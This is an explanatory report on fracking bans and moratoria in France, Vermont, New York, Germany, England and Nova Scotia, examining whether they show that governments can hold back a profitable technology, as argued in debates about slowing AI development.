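# Fracking bans and moratoria as an example of slowing a profitable technology

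## What is fracking, and what was it said to show about AI?

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts natural gas and oil from rock. A crew pumps fluid and sand into the rock at high pressure to crack it, and the trapped gas or oil then flows to a well. The method helped make the United States the world's largest producer of natural gas. But since 2011, France, Vermont, New York, Germany and the United Kingdom have banned or suspended it.

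Fracking bans interest people who think governments or companies could slow the development of AI, because the bans appear to be a counterexample to their opponents' frequent argument that a profitable technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. One source of the comparison is a December 2022 essay by Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts. The essay's only reference to fracking is a single word, so any support for the comparison has to come from the history of fracking itself.

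### How a fracked well works

Shale gas is natural gas held in fine-grained rock. In a conventional field, gas collects in porous rock and flows through the pores to nearby wells. The pores in shale are tiny and poorly connected, so a vertical well produces almost no gas worth selling unless a crew fractures the rock.

The crew first drills straight down, commonly for two kilometres or more, and lines the hole with steel pipe and cement to seal it off from groundwater. Near the shale, the crew gradually turns the drill until it runs sideways inside the layer, then continues for one to several kilometres. Much of the economics depends on this horizontal stretch, because a shale layer may be only tens of metres thick and a vertical well would touch gas-bearing rock only for that distance.

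Next, small explosive charges punch holes through the pipe and cement at the far end of the well. Pumps at the surface push in the fluid until the pressure splits the rock. Inspenet's *Fracking* describes the fluid as water mixed with sand and chemical additives. The sand lodges in the cracks and props them open once the pumps stop. The crew seals off that section, moves back along the well and repeats the job, often dozens of times. When the crew opens the whole well, some of the fluid comes back up with salty water from the rock, and the gas follows. A single well can use tens of millions of litres of water. Its output drops steeply in the first year or two, so a company has to keep drilling new wells to hold production steady.

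### Why it paid, and for whom

The American fracking boom began when existing techniques became cheaper. Companies had been fracturing wells since the 1940s and drilling sideways for decades. In the late 1990s Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, worked out a cheap, watery fracturing fluid that suited the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth, and over the following decade drillers combined it with long horizontal wells. The United States also had plenty of rigs and pipelines, and many American landowners own the gas beneath their land and can lease out the right to extract it.

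The trade site Oil & Gas IQ lists higher American output and lower energy costs first among fracking's advantages. The Independent Petroleum Association of America credits fracking with millions of jobs. National Geographic, which quotes the association, adds that some media reports found the job claims inflated, and that the industry later cut back because of low prices the boom had helped cause.

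Calling fracking "profitable" needs some qualification. *Fracking 2.0 Was a Financial Disaster, Will Fracking 3.0 Be Different?* (2019), from DeSmog, an outlet critical of the industry, describes Chesapeake Energy, one of the best-known shale drillers, betting on extra-long wells to end its losses. Low gas prices help buyers but hurt the companies that sell the gas. A government that refused fracking gave up a chance at cheaper or more secure gas, jobs and tax revenue, but there was no guarantee that drillers would make money.

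### The alleged harms

People worry about both how much water fracking uses and whether it pollutes water supplies. Wells use a great deal of water, and the water that returns to the surface carries salts, metals and some of the additives. Contamination can come from spills, careless disposal of this wastewater, or faulty cement that lets gas leak into an aquifer. Contamination through cracks reaching up from the shale is less likely, since the shale usually lies far below any drinking water.

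Induced seismicity means earth tremors caused by human activity, in this case by injecting fluid underground. The fluid raises the pressure on an existing fault until it slips. Fracturing can do this directly, and so can pumping wastewater into disposal wells, which was the main cause of Oklahoma's earthquake swarms. Most of these tremors are small, but that has not always reassured the people living above them.

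Fracking's air pollution comes from diesel engines, truck traffic, sand dust and vapours that escape from wells and tanks. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal when burned, which Oil & Gas IQ counts in fracking's favour. But natural gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, and some of it leaks before it is burned. This methane adds to warming everywhere, whereas the water problems, tremors and air pollution affect people near the well. National Geographic cites a 2019 Cornell University study that linked fracking to a rapid rise in atmospheric methane.

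These worries kept fracking from becoming popular in the United States but did not stop the industry, so public dislike evidently does not produce a ban by itself. Axios' *Lessons from the fracking fights* (2026) reports a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,085 adults, which found that 51% of Americans opposed expanding fracking and 45% favoured it.

### Bans and moratoria

A ban prohibits fracking indefinitely, usually by statute. A moratorium suspends it until a date, a review or a change of policy, and governments often impose one without a statute. News reports tend to use the two words interchangeably.

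Bans and moratoria differ mostly in what it takes to undo them. Repealing a statutory ban requires winning a vote in a legislature, which reopens the argument in public, while a minister may be able to lift a moratorium with an announcement. Even so, the label is not a reliable way to tell how long a stop will last, because a new majority can repeal a ban, and a moratorium can run on for years if nobody in office wants to be the one to end it.

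### Grace's argument

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote for people who already feared that AI might cause human extinction but had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She thought the first guess should be that slowing AI would "probably" be good. She did not claim to know this, but she thought the idea deserved a decent amount of thought before anyone dropped it. She used "slowing" to cover a general loss of speed, a shift of effort towards less risky work, and a halt to some categories of work until people could be confident of their safety. Such a halt is a moratorium, and she allowed that for some systems it might never end.

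In part of the essay, Grace argues against the belief that technology must follow a more or less fixed path and that trying to block any part of it is futile and extreme. She replies that most possible technologies are never pursued. Many would be useless or harmful to whoever built them, including an AI that would probably destroy its makers. That reply fails if the builders misjudge the danger, or if they profit for a while before the harm occurs. So she also lists technologies that people have good reason to want. She guesses that these have substantial economic value, but their research or uptake looks "drastically slower than it could be" because of worries about safety or ethics.

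Medical research is first on the list. She writes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Nuclear energy is second and fracking third. Gene drives, human cloning, new recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) are further down. She adds that small obstacles can delay even technologies that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces "feebler than commonly thought".

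The third item on Grace's list is the single word "Fracking". She names no country that held it back, gives no figure for what the restraint cost and cites no source. The list of jurisdictions comes from the public record, not from her. In a footnote, she credits some of the inspiration for her list to a spreadsheet and an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The essay, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), covers many delayed and abandoned technologies, from radiological weapons to a Soviet internet, but not fracking. Grace also didn't mention fracking when the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea asked her for precedents in a 2023 interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She talked about medicine and the pause that biologists placed on some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s.

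Her argument would therefore hold without this example, which can't support it until someone fills in the details. Fracking can count only as a case of slow *uptake*, because American companies had already developed the technique and were using it on a large scale by the time France acted.

### A case study that nobody has written

AI Impacts calls what Grace was describing a "resisted technological temptation". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines this as a situation where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology, but passed it up because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. The project set out to collect such cases and record how much value each actor gave up and why.

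AI Impacts' running list from October 2023, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, separates cases that staff had investigated from those that only looked plausible. Staff had fully investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. "Fracking, in some countries" is among the plausible cases, which the project had not investigated, according to the page. As of May 2026, the wiki's site map, which accompanies AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* page on nuclear power, still showed case pages for those three technologies and none for fracking.

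Nobody outside AI Impacts seems to have examined fracking as a precedent for slowing AI. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for precedents for AI protest in geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, ozone-depleting chemicals and genetically modified crops, but the fossil fuel case covers Extinction Rebellion and British climate targets, not shale. In August 2026, Axios compared local fights over fracking wells with local fights over data centres, and drew lessons for companies trying to win communities over.

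Fracking might not pass the project's own test. The actor resisting temptation has to be the government, because a gas company that cannot get a permit has not resisted anything. A government that refuses fracking does forgo revenue and cheaper gas, but many of the harms it fears would fall on its own voters, so refusing looks more like ordinary self-interest than restraint for the sake of others. The methane fits the definition better than the tremors do. It is also unclear who would have captured the value. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thought this uncertainty was the biggest reason to doubt that even the three finished cases showed strong resistance to temptation, and the drillers' losses raise the same doubt about shale.

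### The case for inevitability

Grace links the view she opposes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, quoting his 2014 book *Superintelligence* in a footnote. In an earlier version, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will end up with "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

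Bostrom compares research effort to sand pouring into a box, where the box is the space of possible capabilities. Whoever pours decides where the piles rise first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. Funding choices, and presumably bans, change the order and timing in which capabilities arrive but not the result over a long enough period. Eventually, a neglected capability may become so easy to reach that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom does not treat this conjecture as certain. It would be false if some important capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could have developed the necessary technology and never did.

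Fracking bans such as France's cannot refute this conjecture, because the capability already existed when governments began refusing it, and Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. The conjecture also sets no date. Harrison asks how long the long run is, "A year, a decade, or 300 years?", and points out that even a short pause might matter a great deal.

Fracking could come closer to testing a more recent version of the inevitability view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) concede that societies can delay or regulate a technology but deny that they can forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. They discount nuclear power as a counterexample because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job for nearly the same price. The same objection applies to fracking, perhaps more strongly,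 because shale gas burns like any other natural gas and a country that refuses to drill can often import it.

### Four claims that fracking can test

Grace's essay also makes narrower claims, about how restraint works in practice, and here the record on fracking has more to offer.

She argues that local rules can produce global coordination without a treaty if different places adopt similar ones, whether because their governments share the same interests or because norms spread between them. No treaty forbids fracking, so any spread of restrictions happened in the way she describes. However, the United States kept drilling, and partial spread may be of little use against a danger that one holdout could impose on everybody.

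She also claims that countries with "fairly disparate cultures" have converged on similar caution about many of the technologies on her list, and takes this as evidence that ethical thought and political pressure cross borders. But France, Germany, Britain and two north-eastern American states are not very disparate, and their governments might have reached the same decision because they copied one another or faced similar voters.

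Grace thinks the risk that regulators who do not understand AI will write bad rules matters less than people suppose when the aim is only to slow a broad area of activity, because ill-informed regulation routinely does that, usually unintentionally. Regulators would need real understanding to speed up one particular thing, but not to obstruct. Fracking law is a fair test of this, since a legislature has to define what it is forbidding and a company can look for a method that falls just outside the definition.

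Grace's last claim is that even a short delay is worth having. Huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, she writes, but in that time safety research continues, relations between countries shift and public opinion can turn. She suspects that regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more than that. The dates of the fracking bans and moratoria can show how long they last, but not whether anyone used the time well, which is what matters for AI. It may also matter whether a government acted before or after companies had producing wells. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace guessed that slowing a technology is a lot easier before there are particular people who stand to get "piles of money next year".

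## Where was fracking stopped, and have the stops lasted?

All five restrictions were still in place in early December 2026. France, Vermont, New York and Germany have put theirs into statutes. England's depends on a decision by British ministers, and England is the only one of the five places where the government has let fracking resume after stopping it, in 2012 and for five weeks in 2022.

### France

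In March 2010 the French government granted three permits to explore for shale gas in the south of the country. The oil company Total got the one around Montélimar, and Schuepbach Energy, a small Texan firm, got two, around Nant and Villeneuve-de-Berg. Most residents learned of the permits only months later. By February 2011 thousands of people were demonstrating in Villeneuve-de-Berg. Parliament banned fracking in a law that was enacted on 13 July 2011, before anyone had produced shale gas in France.

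The law bans exploring for or producing oil or gas by drilling a well and then hydraulically fracturing the rock, however little fluid is used. Permit holders had two months to tell the government which techniques they planned to use, and any that named fracturing or failed to reply would lose their permits. In October 2011 the government cancelled all three permits. Total had promised to work without fracturing, and in January 2016 an administrative court ruled that the government had been wrong to cancel its permit. By then the permit's original five-year term had run out, and Total never drilled.

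Schuepbach, which had not given up fracturing, took its case to the Constitutional Council, which decides whether French laws comply with the constitution. The company complained of unequal treatment, because geothermal companies could still fracture rock to extract heat. It also claimed that the ban violated its freedom to do business and its property rights. Finally, it argued that a permanent ban went too far because the precautionary principle calls for provisional measures and more research.

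On 11 October 2013 France's Constitutional Council rejected every argument against the fracking ban. It accepted that Parliament could treat geothermal drilling differently from oil and gas drilling, since the number of wells, the rocks and the additives all differ. It found the limit on business proportionate to the aim of protecting the environment. It held that cancelling a permit does not take property under the constitution, because a permit is only a temporary authorisation. It also held that the precautionary principle had no bearing on a permanent ban. The ruling left opponents of the ban with little option but to persuade Parliament to repeal the law, which takes only an ordinary majority.

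The 2011 law left shale gas itself legal, so a company with a different way of releasing it could still apply for a permit. Arnaud Montebourg, industry minister from 2012 to 2014, wanted research into such alternatives, but President François Hollande refused to allow shale gas exploration while he was in office. Parliament closed most of the loophole on 30 December 2017. Since then the ban has covered any method that raises the fluid pressure in the rock above the pressure from the weight of the rock overhead, except for brief well maintenance.

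The 2017 law ended new exploration permits for all oil and gas and set 1 January 2040 as the general end date for production, with narrow exceptions. Allowing fracking in France would now mean undoing both this law and the earlier fracking ban. More recently, Georges Patient, a senator for French Guiana, has campaigned to let the overseas territories look for oil and gas again, which would loosen the 2017 law but leave the fracking ban in place.

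### Vermont

Vermont became the first US state to prohibit fracking by statute when Governor Peter Shumlin signed its ban on 16 May 2012. The state produces no gas and has no known deposit worth extracting. Legislators acted on reports of polluted groundwater elsewhere.

The text is short and broad. It covers any fracturing meant to produce oil or gas, whatever the volume of fluid, so companies can't avoid the ban by using less. It also forbids collecting, storing, treating or disposing of fracking wastewater in the state. The wastewater rule has more practical effect than the ban on fracturing, because companies in other states produce wastewater and have to put it somewhere.

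The legislature could repeal the ban at any time and has not. This is very weak evidence that bans last, since no company has had a reason to lobby for repeal.

### New York

New York has gas in the Marcellus Shale, which runs under the south of the state and into Pennsylvania, where drillers were already at work in 2008. In July of that year Governor David Paterson ordered the state's environmental regulator to update its generic environmental impact statement, which reviews a whole class of projects. The existing statement, from 1992, did not cover long horizontal wells that each used millions of gallons of water. The state can withhold permits during such a review, and the regulator issued none for these wells until the update was finished. A company could in principle have paid for a full review of its own well, but the industry waited.

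New York had not yet decided to ban fracking. In December 2010 Paterson vetoed a short moratorium passed by the legislature and instead issued an executive order prolonging the review. A revised draft in September 2011, under Governor Andrew Cuomo, would have opened most of the Marcellus acreage to drilling while protecting the areas that supply water to New York City and Syracuse. If the review had finished then, New York would probably have allowed fracking.

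A year later, the regulator asked the state's health department to examine the draft. The department published its review on 17 December 2014. It found too much uncertainty about fracking's health effects and about whether safeguards would work, though it did not find that fracking had been proved dangerous. It recommended that the state not go ahead until it knew more. Cuomo's administration announced the same day that it would prohibit high-volume fracking, and the regulator made this formal in June 2015. By then the state had kept the industry out for almost seven years by withholding permits, without the legislature voting on a permanent ban.

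Towns in New York had meanwhile been passing their own bans. In June 2014 the state's highest court upheld the bans in Dryden and Middlefield, ruling that state oil and gas law did not take away a town's power over land use. Parts of the shale would therefore have stayed closed to fracking even if the state regulator had approved it.

A later governor's officials could have reopened the 2015 decision with a new review. The legislature removed that possibility in April 2020 by writing the prohibition into the state budget. The statute bars permits for gas wells fractured with a total of 300,000 gallons (about 1,100 cubic metres) of water or more across all stages. Smaller jobs have been legal throughout. The same legislation suspended fracturing with gelled propane, a waterless method that some landowners had hoped to use instead.

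In 2023 Southern Tier Solutions wrote to thousands of landowners, offering to lease their land and extract gas with another substitute for water, carbon dioxide. The proposal fell outside New York's 2020 definition of fracking, which counted only water. The legislature passed a bill to ban fracking with carbon dioxide too, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, before anyone had used the loophole.

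### Germany

German companies had been fracturing rock in Lower Saxony since 1961 to produce tight gas, which is gas held in dense sandstone. Protests began when ExxonMobil and others started looking for gas in shale and coal seams. New fracturing stopped in 2011 while the authorities and the industry waited for rules.

The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, passed those rules in June 2016, and they took effect in February 2017 as part of the federal water law. The authorities must refuse permission to fracture shale, clay, marl or coal seams for oil or gas. Sandstone is exempt, so fracturing for tight gas remains legal under stricter conditions and outside drinking water protection areas. The German ban therefore depends on the type of rock rather than on the amount of water used, as New York's does.

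The law also allows up to four test wells in the prohibited rocks, for research only and with the consent of the state concerned. An expert commission was to study the results, and in 2021 the Bundestag was to review whether the ban was still appropriate. No company drilled a test well, so the commission reported in 2021 without results from any German experiments. The Bundestag did not change the ban, which has no expiry date and so stayed in force without further action.

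Christian Lindner, then finance minister and leader of the pro-business Free Democrats, called for ending Germany's ban on shale fracking during the 2022 gas crisis, but his coalition partners, the Social Democrats and Greens, would not agree. The coalition that took office in May 2025 is friendlier to domestic gas. In its founding agreement, it promised to use the country's potential for conventional gas production, and that July the cabinet approved a treaty with the Netherlands on gas drilling near the North Sea island of Borkum. Both steps add to German gas production but leave the shale ban in place.

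### The United Kingdom

On 1 April 2011 the company Cuadrilla set off a magnitude 2.3 tremor while fracking Britain's first shale gas well, at Preese Hall near Blackpool. A weaker one followed in May. Work stopped, and the government kept fracking on hold until December 2012, when it let companies resume under a traffic-light system that required them to stop injecting after a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. This first pause did what defenders of moratoria usually promise, since the industry resumed after ministers had commissioned studies and written a safety rule.

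Cuadrilla began fracturing at a second Lancashire site, Preston New Road, in October 2018. Despite the rule, the fracturing caused another tremor in August 2019, of magnitude 2.9. The industry regulator concluded that it could not reliably predict how large such tremors would be. On 2 November 2019 the government announced a moratorium in England.

England's moratorium is a government policy rather than an act of Parliament. Under the Infrastructure Act 2015, a company needs the secretary of state's consent to frack, and since 2019 the policy has been to presume against giving it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have separate policies against fracking. For example, *Petroleum Exploration and Licensing (Repeal) Bill* (Stennett, 2026) traces Northern Ireland's restriction to a 2015 planning rule against extracting gas by unconventional means until there is enough evidence on the environmental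 effects.

Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, during an energy crisis, and her government lifted the English moratorium on 22 September. The same day, it published a review by the British Geological Survey, which found that forecasting these tremors remained a scientific challenge. Truss promised that fracking would go ahead only with local support, but her government never settled how to measure it. On 19 October Labour forced a Commons vote on the issue. The government won, but the vote was chaotic, with Conservative MPs arguing over whether it was a test of confidence, and Truss resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on 27 October, and no company fractured a well during the 35 days it was lifted.

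### What the English moratorium leaves out

The moratorium applies only to "associated hydraulic fracturing", which the Petroleum Act 1998 defines as fracturing shale, or rock encased in shale, with more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid at each stage or more than 10,000 in total. The moratorium doesn't stop a company that stays below both figures, though the company still needs planning permission and several permits.

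Egdon Resources carried out lower-volume fracking at Wressle in North Lincolnshire in 2021, while the moratorium was in force. It used a "proppant squeeze", which fractures only the rock near the well, with a small amount of fluid. Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) lists three sites where operators now want to use lower-volume methods: Wressle again, West Newton in East Yorkshire and Burniston in North Yorkshire.

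Alison Hume, the Labour MP whose constituency includes Burniston, argued for closing this gap in a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She said that a squeeze has the same purpose and risks as any other fracking, and that the Burniston plan involves more fluid than Cuadrilla injected on any single day in the week before the 2019 tremor. She also cited a 2020 summary of studies for the regulator, which found that nobody could yet predict tremors accurately from variables such as the volume, rate or pressure of the fluid. She wanted fracking to be defined by the process, regardless of volume, roughly as it is in Vermont.

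Energy minister Michael Shanks replied that the evidence did not show the same risks at low volumes, though he was willing to look at more. In January 2026 *Government revised response* (2026), the UK Government's reply to a petition, still described the policy as under internal review. By September another energy minister, Martin McCluskey, had ruled out a ban. He told MPs that low-volume jobs target different rocks, make cracks close to the well and usually take one short stage, and that there was no clear evidence that they caused tremors people could feel.

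The 2020 finding counts against using fluid volume to measure danger, and so against the threshold Parliament set. But it doesn't show that squeezes cause noticeable earthquakes, and Hume gave no example of one that had. Ministers have a reasonable case for treating small jobs differently if the only concern is tremors, but the threshold makes little sense if the concern is methane or new fossil fuel production, as it also is for Hume.

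### Does the Energy Independence Bill ban fracking?

The Labour government has promised to end fracking "for good", and it introduced the Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026. Holder's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) lists permanently blocking fracking projects among the bill's aims. In May, the government had described the bill in a summary of its plans as "delivering the commitment to ban fracking" (quoted in Argus Media, *UK to introduce Energy Independence Bill*, 2026).

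Ministers' more detailed accounts are narrower. In a written answer in June, the energy minister Lord Whitehead said that the bill would stop new licences to explore new fields, including any that companies could use to frack for shale gas in England, and that the moratorium would continue for existing licences. McCluskey said the same in September and maintained that ending new licences would amount to banning fracking in law. After the bill's publication, Full Fact's *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2026) said the bill would remove the regulator's power to grant new exploration and production licences. The bill's long title, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), refers to "activities relating to petroleum" and does not mention fracking.

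On these accounts, the bill would ban new licences but not fracking itself. Hume counted 66 existing oil and gas licences in England, many of them unused, and Shanks confirmed that the government would not revoke them. If the bill passes in this form, a future government will need an act of Parliament to license new areas, but it could allow fracking in areas already licensed just by changing the policy on consents, as Truss did. 350.org's *Ban fracking* (2026), a petition for a law against fracking at any volume, makes a similar complaint about the present moratorium.

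The moratorium could still be reversed. Reform UK, a right-wing party, wants to end it, and its MP Richard Tice told the Commons in September that it was "dogmatic and stubborn" to leave shale gas in the ground. The bill is not yet law. On 2 December the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026) announced the bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its general principles. MPs could try to add a real ban on fracking during committee scrutiny, which follows the second reading.

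### Two gas price shocks

High gas prices are the most obvious reason to abandon a fracking ban, and Europe has had two large price shocks since these restrictions began. In 2022 Russia cut its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine, and European wholesale prices peaked in August at more than ten times their usual level. Germany and France kept their bans, even though Germany had depended heavily on Russian gas. Prices also rose in the United States, but neither New York nor Vermont changed its law. England was the only one of these places to lift its restrictions, and it soon reinstated them.

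The second shock came with the war between the United States, Israel and Iran in 2026. Oil approached $150 a barrel in April, according to Stennett, and attacks on Qatar's gas export plants caused a worldwide shortage. On 13 April, Northern Ireland's economy minister introduced a bill to end all onshore petroleum licensing there. The devolved government had agreed in February to legislate, before the fighting began, and it went ahead despite the crisis. The British government announced its own licensing bill a month later, and Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, has kept both the bill and the moratorium.

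British ministers responded to the pressure for more domestic fuel by turning to offshore oil and gas rather than fracking. In October they approved production at Jackdaw, a North Sea gas field whose licences are decades old. The bill would also create certificates allowing companies to drill next to existing fields, which could yield around 60 million barrels of oil, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026). A government can more easily keep fracking stopped if it has existing fields to draw on.

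The restrictions therefore survived two serious tests, though a long period of high prices would perhaps be a harder one. A country with no shale industry would need years to drill enough wells to affect its supply, so lifting a ban would have done little to lower heating bills that winter.

### A reversal in Nova Scotia

A legislature can abandon a ban even without a gas shortage, as happened in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia. The province passed a law against high-volume fracking in shale in 2014, after an independent review advised against going ahead until the province had done more research and won public consent. The restriction stayed in place through the 2022 price shock. In early 2025, with President Donald Trump threatening tariffs on Canadian goods, Premier Tim Houston argued that the province had to develop its own resources. His party had won a large majority a few months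 earlier, and in February his government introduced a bill to lift the restrictions on fracking and uranium mining. The bill became law in March.

Nova Scotia undid its ten-year-old statutory ban in about five weeks, roughly as long as Truss's reversal of the English moratorium lasted. The other statutory bans survived because no governing majority wanted to repeal them. Repeal did not immediately produce any gas in Nova Scotia, because the province had no shale industry waiting to start. Later in 2025 it funded a programme at Dalhousie University to encourage companies to explore.

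| Place | Legal instrument | What remains legal | Who could undo it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Statutes of 2011 and 2017 | Geothermal fracturing; existing conventional production, generally until 2040 | Parliament | In force |
| Vermont | Statute of 2012 | No fracturing for oil or gas | State legislature | In force |
| New York | Permits withheld from 2008; regulator's decision of 2015; statutes of 2020 and 2024 | Fracturing with less than 300,000 gallons of water | State legislature | In force |
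| Germany | Statute of 2016 | Tight gas fracturing in sandstone; up to four research wells | Federal parliament | In force; no research wells drilled |
| United Kingdom (England) | Ministerial moratorium of 2019, lifted and restored in 2022 | Fracturing below the fluid threshold | Secretary of state | In force; bill to end new licences before the Commons |

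## Why did these governments refuse fracking, and how much did they give up?

Public opposition explains the refusals better than anything else researchers have tested, though it mostly succeeded where the gas industry was small or absent. The governments' losses are harder to estimate, because most of these governments stopped companies before anyone knew whether the gas was worth extracting. Vermont probably gave up nothing, and France and Britain less than early estimates implied. Some New York landowners seem to have lost a lot.

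### Public concern

Van de Graaf and two colleagues (2018) compared how 16 European Union countries regulated shale gas. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which codes each country for a set of conditions and looks for conditions, or combinations of them, that reliably accompany an outcome. Countries with a high level of public concern regulated shale gas restrictively, whatever other conditions they had. Economic competitiveness, the parties in government and the division of power between levels of government mattered only in combination with other conditions, and energy security made no difference.

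That last result is surprising, but the cases of Bulgaria and Poland support it. Both countries depended heavily on Russian gas. Bulgaria banned fracking in January 2012 after weeks of protest, less than a year after giving the American company Chevron an exploration permit, while Poland tried to attract drillers. Drawing on a large set of interviews, Goldthau and LaBelle (2016), in *The Power of Policy Regimes*, attributed the difference to the strength of each country's policy regime, roughly how firmly its institutions, interest groups and prevailing ideas support a policy. Such backing can perhaps help a government withstand protests that would force a weaker one to give in.

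A comparison of 16 countries can't establish that public concern caused the restrictions, since politicians who oppose fracking can also make voters worry about it. The comparison also doesn't explain why people worried more in some places than in others.

These governments refused fracking partly because activists organised against it. In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) studied the effects of *Gasland*, a 2010 American documentary in which people living near gas wells set fire to their tap water. They followed 3,322 cities in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia from July 2010 to May 2013, recording day by day where activists held anti-fracking events and where councils passed bans. Their estimates imply that a screening within five miles raised the rate of such events by about 45% over the next two months, and by about 19% over four months. Cities were more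 likely to ban fracking if they had more events or were near cities that had already banned it. Once the researchers accounted for the events, the screenings had no clear separate effect on bans, so the film seems to have contributed to bans mainly by getting people to organise.

Activists often chose where to show the film, presumably in places already inclined to protest. Vasi and colleagues got similar results when they compared matched cities with and without screenings, but matching can't remove differences that nobody measured. Their list of events came from an activist website, and they couldn't tell a library debate from a large street march.

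Kadar (2014), in a thesis comparing France with Poland, concluded that the anti-fracking movement was the most important factor behind the French ban. Research by Sébastien Chailleux and Philippe Zittoun, summarised in *What is Fracking a Case of?* (Cantoni, Foltyn and colleagues, 2023), may explain why the government gave way so fast. Before 2011, a specialist service in the French administration handled shale gas as a technical matter of geology and mining law, and the politicians above it barely noticed. When the demonstrations began, ministers had made no public case for shale gas and had little to defend.

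### Parties and elections

In the United States, Democrats signed the bans in Vermont and New York. In Europe, however, a conservative majority passed the French ban, a coalition led by Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats passed the German one, and a Conservative government that had spent years promoting shale gas stopped fracking in England.

Election dates fit the decisions somewhat better. French legislators banned fracking less than a year before a presidential election. British ministers announced their moratorium four days after MPs voted for an early election. A government survey that year found 12% of the public in favour of fracking and 40% against. Governor Cuomo waited until six weeks after his re-election in November 2014 to announce New York's ban. In that year's Democratic primary, he had lost about a third of the vote to Zephyr Teachout, who wanted a ban.

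The timing of these decisions can't prove that the motives were electoral. The British government had also just received a regulator's report on the tremors, and Cuomo had just received a health review. But a politician concerned about voters could choose when to receive such advice as well as when to act on it.

### Scientific uncertainty

New York's officials justified their decision by citing uncertainty about health and safety. Pennsylvania's officials had access to much the same research, and companies there drilled 7,797 unconventional wells between 2005 and 2014. Uncertainty therefore explains the states' different decisions only if New York was also less willing to take the risk.

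Germany offers a better test because its ban came with a scientific review. Cantoni and colleagues report that in 2021 the expert commission found no scientific evidence of major risks if companies used fracking correctly and followed current standards. The commission had no German test wells to study, but it advised policymakers to reconsider shale gas carefully. Its findings evidently weren't enough to change their minds, and climate policy gave them a separate reason to keep the ban.

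England's refusal comes closest to being driven by a scientific finding. Ministers had supported the industry through years of protest, but changed course after the regulator's report on the 2019 tremor.

### Who owns the gas

American landowners often own the minerals under their land, so drilling can make them rich. In Pennsylvania, companies paid an average of about $2,700 an acre just for signing a lease, and the law guaranteed the owner at least 12.5% of the value of the gas. By late 2012, landowners in one county, Bradford, had received $160 million in royalties. *Valuation of Expectations* (Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang, 2015) collects these figures and cites a survey in which most owners with mineral rights were satisfied with local drilling and most without them were not.

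In France, Germany and Britain, the state controls the right to extract oil and gas, so households near a well would have had to put up with lorry traffic without receiving royalties. British companies tried to make up for this by promising communities £100,000 for each fracked exploration site and 1% of later revenue, which was far less than an American landowner could expect.

Ownership of the gas alone doesn't determine whether a government allows fracking, though. Poland welcomed drilling although the state owns the gas. New York refused it, even though landowners there owned the gas and several dozen towns passed resolutions supporting shale development in 2012. Most of the state's voters lived far from drillable shale and could expect no royalties.

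### Towns that already had wells

In *No Fracking Way* (2018), Cecot examined 688 New York towns in counties above the shale. Between 2010 and 2013, 57 of them banned fracking and 123 adopted moratoria. Towns were less likely to adopt a ban if they had a history of oil and gas drilling or if companies had already applied to drill horizontal wells there. Familiarity may have calmed people's fears, or the industry may have had more influence in those towns, but Cecot's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

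Towns with more to lose from polluted water were more likely to ban fracking, but the effect was small. When reliance on private wells, water use by livestock and the number of household wells each rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), the likelihood of a ban rose by about 1% in total. The best predictor of a moratorium, by contrast, was the county's recycling rate, and Cecot suggests that moratoria may have been symbolic gestures. Towns gave up little by adopting them while the state was withholding permits.

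Residents of Denton, Texas, voted to ban fracking in November 2014, even though the town sits on the Barnett Shale and had more than 270 gas wells inside its limits. The campaign against the ban raised over $700,000, more than ten times as much as the ban's supporters, according to Hernandez-Arthur's (2026) Axios article comparing fracking with data centres. Nearly 59% voted for the ban, including voters in precincts that backed the Republican Greg Abbott for governor.

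Within hours of Denton's adoption of the ban, the Texas land office and the Texas Oil & Gas Association sued, according to ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers. The court never had to rule, because in May 2015 Governor Abbott signed House Bill 40, which took control of oil and gas operations away from cities. Cities kept some say over surface activity, but their rules had to be commercially reasonable and could not effectively prohibit an operation, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs HB 40 Into Law* (2015). Abbott said the law protected property rights and warned of a "patchwork of local regulations" (Texas Tribune, *Abbott Signs Denton Fracking Bill*, 2015). Denton's council repealed the ban in June.

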